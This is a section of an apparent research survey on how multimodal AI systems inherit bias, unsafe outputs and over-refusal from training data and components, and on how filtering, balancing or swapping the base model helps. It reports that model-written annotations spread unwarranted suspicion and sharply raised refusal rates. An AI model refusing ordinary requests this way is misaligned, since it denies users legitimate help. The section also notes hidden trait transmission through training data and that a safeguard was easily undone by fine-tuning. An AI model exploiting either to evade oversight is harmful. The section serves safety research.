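### When another model writes the examples

Most of the datasets in this section contain text written by a language model, so systems trained on them can also inherit that model's faults. A system trained on VLGuard learns to classify content as harmful the way GPT-4V does, including any groups or subjects that GPT-4V flags too readily. GPT-4V also judged whether the trained models were helpful, so this evaluation was unlikely to detect faults that came from GPT-4V itself.

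Deng and colleagues measured how faulty annotations can spread, using existing notes on users' intentions from the safety dataset Meerkat-Safe. Some notes attributed motives that neither the picture nor the request supported, or gave a harmful interpretation where a harmless one was just as plausible. Showing them to Qwen3-VL-4B raised the share of answers that opened with a refusal from 12.9% to 45.0%. Training on them lowered the pass rate on MOSSBench from 29.3% to 12.6%, so the student model had learned the same suspicion without receiving the notes themselves.

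Models also wrote the replacement notes, which worked well, but the procedure was different. One step recorded only what was visible, another recorded only what the request said, and a final check rejected unsupported motives and ready-made refusals. For tasks such as counting, Yin and colleagues had GPT write only sentence templates and filled in the answers from existing annotations, so GPT could not invent a number.

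Checks of this kind catch faults that a reader could spot. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning, in which training data pass on a model's traits through signals with no visible meaning. If this also happens in multimodal training, reading every example would not be enough to keep out the faults of the model that wrote them.

### What developers report

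Developers' reports give less detail than the academic studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with forbidden requests that combine text and images, scored by how often the response is safe. Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals separately, and found fewer in Astra.

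For ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, OpenAI also uses a separate model to check the input text and pictures and the finished image. This can stop an offensive picture from reaching the user, but it doesn't make the generator any less likely to produce one.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in evaluations that included bias, and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It had described Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in similar terms in June. The bias tests listed in one of Anthropic's system cards cover political even-handedness, election integrity and *BBQ*. *BBQ* is text-only, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model responds to photographs. Photographs made most systems in *CSR-Bench* more likely to judge people.

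## What filtering the data or replacing the base model removes

Safety tuning can stop a model from giving harmful answers that it is still able to produce. If the model inherits its faults from its training data and components, developers should act earlier, by removing bad material before training or building the system from better components.

### How filters choose what to drop

One way developers filter web data is hash matching, which computes a short code from every image and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. An exact code such as MD5 changes if a single pixel changes, so tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compare fingerprints that stay similar after small edits. Neither method can find an illegal image that nobody has reported.

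Classifiers can find new material, but they also miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones. An image classifier estimates the probability that an image is explicit, and the developer chooses a cut-off. Toxicity classifiers work the same way on text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive. CLIP scores measure only how well a caption matches its image.

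According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal data before training, and they plan to add filters for individual harms.

### Re-LAION-5B and models already trained

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known material, and the Stanford researcher who had reported the images supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own images in 2023, so nobody had to open a picture. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as live, and most of the others probably no longer work.

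LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only material already on the lists, because abuse images that nobody had reported would not have matched.

LAION then used its classifier for a broader clean-up. One version of the new dataset leaves out pairs with suspicious keywords if the image scored above 0.95 for being unsafe. A stricter version uses a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most explicit images. The first version drops about 65 million of the original 5.8 billion pairs (1.1%), and the second drops about 176 million (3.0%). Most of the known abuse images had scored above 0.99, so a cut-off at that level would have kept them out of the original dataset. LAION also logged 92 samples that scored below 0.95, which that cut-off would have missed.

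People who still hold the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that are no longer included. These links include tens of millions of harmless ones, which makes the few illegal ones hard to identify.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Stanford's report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), and the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the platform Hugging Face. Anyone who had downloaded the weights still has them. New models trained on Re-LAION-5B will not learn from the known abuse images, but they will probably still learn the stereotypes, because even the stricter version keeps 97% of the image-text pairs.

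The images used to train nudity classifiers can have the same problem. Researchers build such classifiers with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images in it that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher share than the known matches in LAION-5B, perhaps because NudeNet's sources included pornography sites.

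NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Some developers may have unknowingly relied on illegal images to keep illegal images out of their data, though the finding doesn't show that these classifiers work badly. Checking NudeNet against existing hash lists would have caught many of the illegal images.

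### Whom the CLIP filter excludes

Hong and colleagues measured the side effects of CLIP filtering on CommonPool, the collection behind the DataComp benchmark. They applied the usual filter to 12.8 million pairs, kept the 30% with the highest similarity scores, and compared how often different groups passed.

Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language. In about 11,000 images where Amazon's software detected exactly one face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce.

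Their results for race don't fit that pattern. White faces made up about two-thirds of the images but passed less often than Black or Latino faces. Only Asian faces passed less often. Software assigned all these labels, so they are uncertain. Websites may also caption pictures of some groups better than others, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP is reacting to the people shown.

The CLIP filter also removed most of the explicit captions that an earlier text filter had missed. In a sample of roughly 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found 211 such captions, of which 11 (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. If the sample is representative, about 350,000 explicit captions would remain after filtering the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs.

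The study examined the data without training encoders on it. Losing so many pictures of some groups could help explain why, in the comparison of 131 encoders, those trained on the most carefully filtered data showed the most social bias. Training one encoder on the filtered pairs and another on an unfiltered sample of the same size would test this.

### Balancing who appears with what

Developers can change how often each group appears with a subject instead of removing the subject. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 encoders to test this. Because they altered the data themselves, their results are stronger evidence of cause than comparisons of encoders that others had trained.

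They distinguished two biases. Representation bias is a general lean towards one group, such as matching pictures without people to "man" more often than to "woman". Association bias links a group to something in particular, such as an occupation. In the data, it is

$$\text{AB} = \max_{k,r}\left|P(y_r \mid s_k=1) - P(y_r \mid s_k=0)\right|$$

where $s_k$ records whether an example belongs to group *k*, and $y_r$ whether it involves occupation *r*. If 12% of the examples with men involve engineers and 4% of the others do, the difference is 0.08, and the formula takes the largest such difference.

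Each encoder learned from a billion examples. For the balanced versions, the researchers selected pairs so that women and men appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation, which removed about 10% of the data. In some versions they also removed the correlation between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. Without this step, an encoder that associates machinery with men might still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery.

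Balancing the data reduced both biases, but the order of training affected them differently. Representation bias depended mostly on the data an encoder was trained on last, even if that was only a tenth of its training. Association bias changed gradually with the total share of balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short final round of training on balanced data can therefore correct an encoder's general lean towards men, but not its specific stereotypes. The lean could return if a developer later trains the encoder on ordinary web pictures, as often happens when building a multimodal system.

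Removing the additional links from the data reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because no selection of image-caption pairs could meet so many conditions at once. Encoders trained on balanced data were better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions. With filtered data and a newer design, SigLIP, balancing no longer hurt caption matching and raised caption retrieval from 86% to 87%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough for fair behaviour in later uses. They did not test assistants built on these encoders.

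### A controlled test with image generators

In the clearest experiment on removing unsafe pictures from training data, *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce unsafe pictures.

| Training data | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|
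| 9.6% unsafe images | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as in the original data | 20.6% |
| No image flagged by one classifier | 16.6% |
| No image flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by one classifier | 23.1% |
| No image flagged by one classifier, with the Safe-CLIP text encoder | 9.6% |
| No image flagged by one classifier, then fine-tuning on safe images | 25.3% |

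Filtering the original data prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe pictures. The paper's higher figure of 35% compares the filtered data with a set to which the researchers had added unsafe images. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, so filtering made no measurable difference for people who weren't asking for such content.

The share of unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no clear effect on hate and self-harm. A generator can evidently combine harmless elements into a hateful scene, which a filter that checks training images one at a time cannot prevent.

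Replacing the pretrained text encoder worked better than filtering the data. The encoder stayed frozen in all versions. With filtered data, 14.7% of the generator's pictures were unsafe with CLIP's text encoder and 9.6% with the safety-trained Safe-CLIP, which has the same architecture. This supports the view that the weakness is inherited from the pretrained part, at least when that part stays frozen.

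The last row of the table supports the fine-tuning account. All four classifiers had rated the fine-tuning images as safe, yet the unsafe rate rose by almost nine percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic and therefore more likely to count as unsafe. Cleaner data still helped after fine-tuning, but the gap between the cleanest and least clean versions narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

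### Removing facts and removing habits

For text, filtering has worked best against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. The other filter differed only in the last phase of training, when it kept documents that matched the list but that a small classifier had classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

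The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of other abilities. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully restore that knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of it, but quickly defeated a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

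O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against tendencies such as toxicity as it does against precise facts. A model can learn a precise fact only from the few documents that contain it, but it can pick up contempt for a group from many ordinary ones. Social bias, offensive language and readiness to answer harmful requests are all tendencies. Models also learn to expect that chickens have two legs, but that is a fact nobody would want to filter out.

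*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made models produce less toxic output but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for quality also made them worse at recognising it, but increased their toxic output.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a clean web collection, with or without posts from the forum 4chan, and tried several ways of making them less toxic. One of these, steering, shifts a model's internal vectors away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on one test, where lower is better.

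| Training data | Untreated | Fine-tuned on good answers | Preference training | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but easier to correct. The researchers suggest that it represents toxicity more distinctly, so correcting it interferes less with everything else the model has learned. But the advantage was small with ordinary fine-tuning and depended on the test. At settings that damaged general language ability about equally, the 4chan model's toxicity score was 8.2 on one test, against 19.8 for the model trained without 4chan, but 14.3 against 13.3 on another. The scores came from Perspective API, which has faults of its own. The result is a good reason to test a toxicity filter together with the later safety training,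 but a weak reason to add abusive text to a dataset.

The timing of safety measures may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested models after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics and found an advantage in introducing these measures at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

None of these experiments included vision-language fine-tuning. The Wikipedia result suggests that removed facts would stay removed unless the model learned them again from captions or text inside pictures. No comparable result supports a prediction about toxicity. A test would be fairly easy because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could connect each model to the same image encoder with the LLaVA recipe and check whether any of the filtered content returns.

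### Starting from a better base model

A base model's good behaviour does not carry over reliably, so changing the base is not the simple repair it would otherwise be. The closest to a controlled swap is in Lee, Kim and colleagues' study of vision-language adaptation, which built one system on LLaMA-2-Chat, the base model with preference training for safety, and another on Tulu 2. The LLaMA-2-Chat system's rate of unsafe answers to typed requests was about ten percentage points lower, but it was no safer with pictures.

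Replacing the base model may do more to reduce social bias. The study of 22 assistants found less gender bias about occupations in the LLaVA-1.6 versions built on Vicuna than in the one built on Mistral, but this comparison covers few base models and only one kind of bias.

Recent evidence comes mostly from unified models, which interpret and generate images. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language, vision-language and unified models and concluded that unified models do not reliably stay as safe as the language models they are built on.

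BLIP3-o and UniWorld-V1 both use a frozen Qwen2.5-VL to write their answers. In *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), their unsafe-answer rates on three tests with written output were within about one percentage point of Qwen2.5-VL's own, which ranged from 44% to 49%. When asked for pictures, the two systems produced unsafe ones about 60% of the time. A safer base would probably make the written answers safer, but it might not improve the pictures, which a separate component draws. Peng and colleagues point out that this split between writing and drawing makes it hard for open unified models to refuse a request for an unsafe image.

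A low unsafe-answer rate after a swap can also mean that the new system is less capable. Show-o, an older model, gave no unsafe answers on one of the three tests. Its average risk rating was exactly 1, the score for a harmless answer, whereas a refusal scores 0. It apparently never refused and was unable to give a harmful answer.

Comparing successive products doesn't isolate the effect of the base model either. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found that safety generally improved with scale in the Qwen series, but more for widely used languages than for others. In Li and colleagues' study of safety neurons, a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 90.7% to 76.9%, while any picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85.6% to at least 88%. The two systems differ in size, encoder and later training as well as base model.

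### Training on text and images from the start

The strongest argument for training a single network on both images and text is that it could reduce answers that ignore the picture. An and colleagues note that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the language model, which limits how well the two work together.

*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. Freezing the image encoder while training a LLaVA-NeXT system hardly changed how its reliance on language developed. The paper therefore attributes the problem mainly to the training objective, which is to predict each word from what came before. Natively multimodal models usually have the same objective, so they might learn the same shortcut. But the experiment didn't vary the objective, so it makes this explanation plausible without testing it. Qwen2.5-VL also relied less on language than LLaVA-1.5 did, which the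 paper attributes to a stronger encoder.

The ten-model comparison described earlier found almost no difference in refusals between natively multimodal models and those with an attached encoder, but the label "native" is too loose for a clean comparison. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui's experiments on when to add images had the right design, but they measured only performance on text and images. Adding tests of bias and refusals to similar experiments would show whether early joint training removes faults or only changes where they come from.

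### Cost, reach and reversibility

The remedies differ most in how much training a developer has to repeat. Replacing the base model means training at least a new connector and usually repeating all the later tuning. This training took about a day for LLaVA-1.5 but would take far longer for a system trained on trillions of tokens. Filtering takes little compute, but it has no effect until someone trains a model on the filtered data.

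| Remedy | Main cost | What it reaches | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Access to hash lists | Known illegal images, in future models only | Training on an uncleaned copy |
| Filtering explicit images | A classifier and a new training run | Part of the sexual content, little of the hate | Partly, even fine-tuning on safe images |
| Filtering text | Under 1% extra computation, plus a new training run | Specific knowledge, less so toxicity | Prompts that supply the information, or long training on it |
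| Balancing groups | Labels for people, about 10% of the data and a new training run | The chosen groups and occupations | Later training on unbalanced data, especially for representation bias |
| Replacing the base model | Repeating the joint training | Mainly written answers | The joint training itself |
| Joint training from the start | A complete training run | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers may also want to reverse a filter that removed too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that developers could teach a model the missing material fairly efficiently without retraining it from scratch, while an outsider would still find this expensive. Restoring people whom a CLIP filter excluded is harder, because the developer would first have to find out who is missing.
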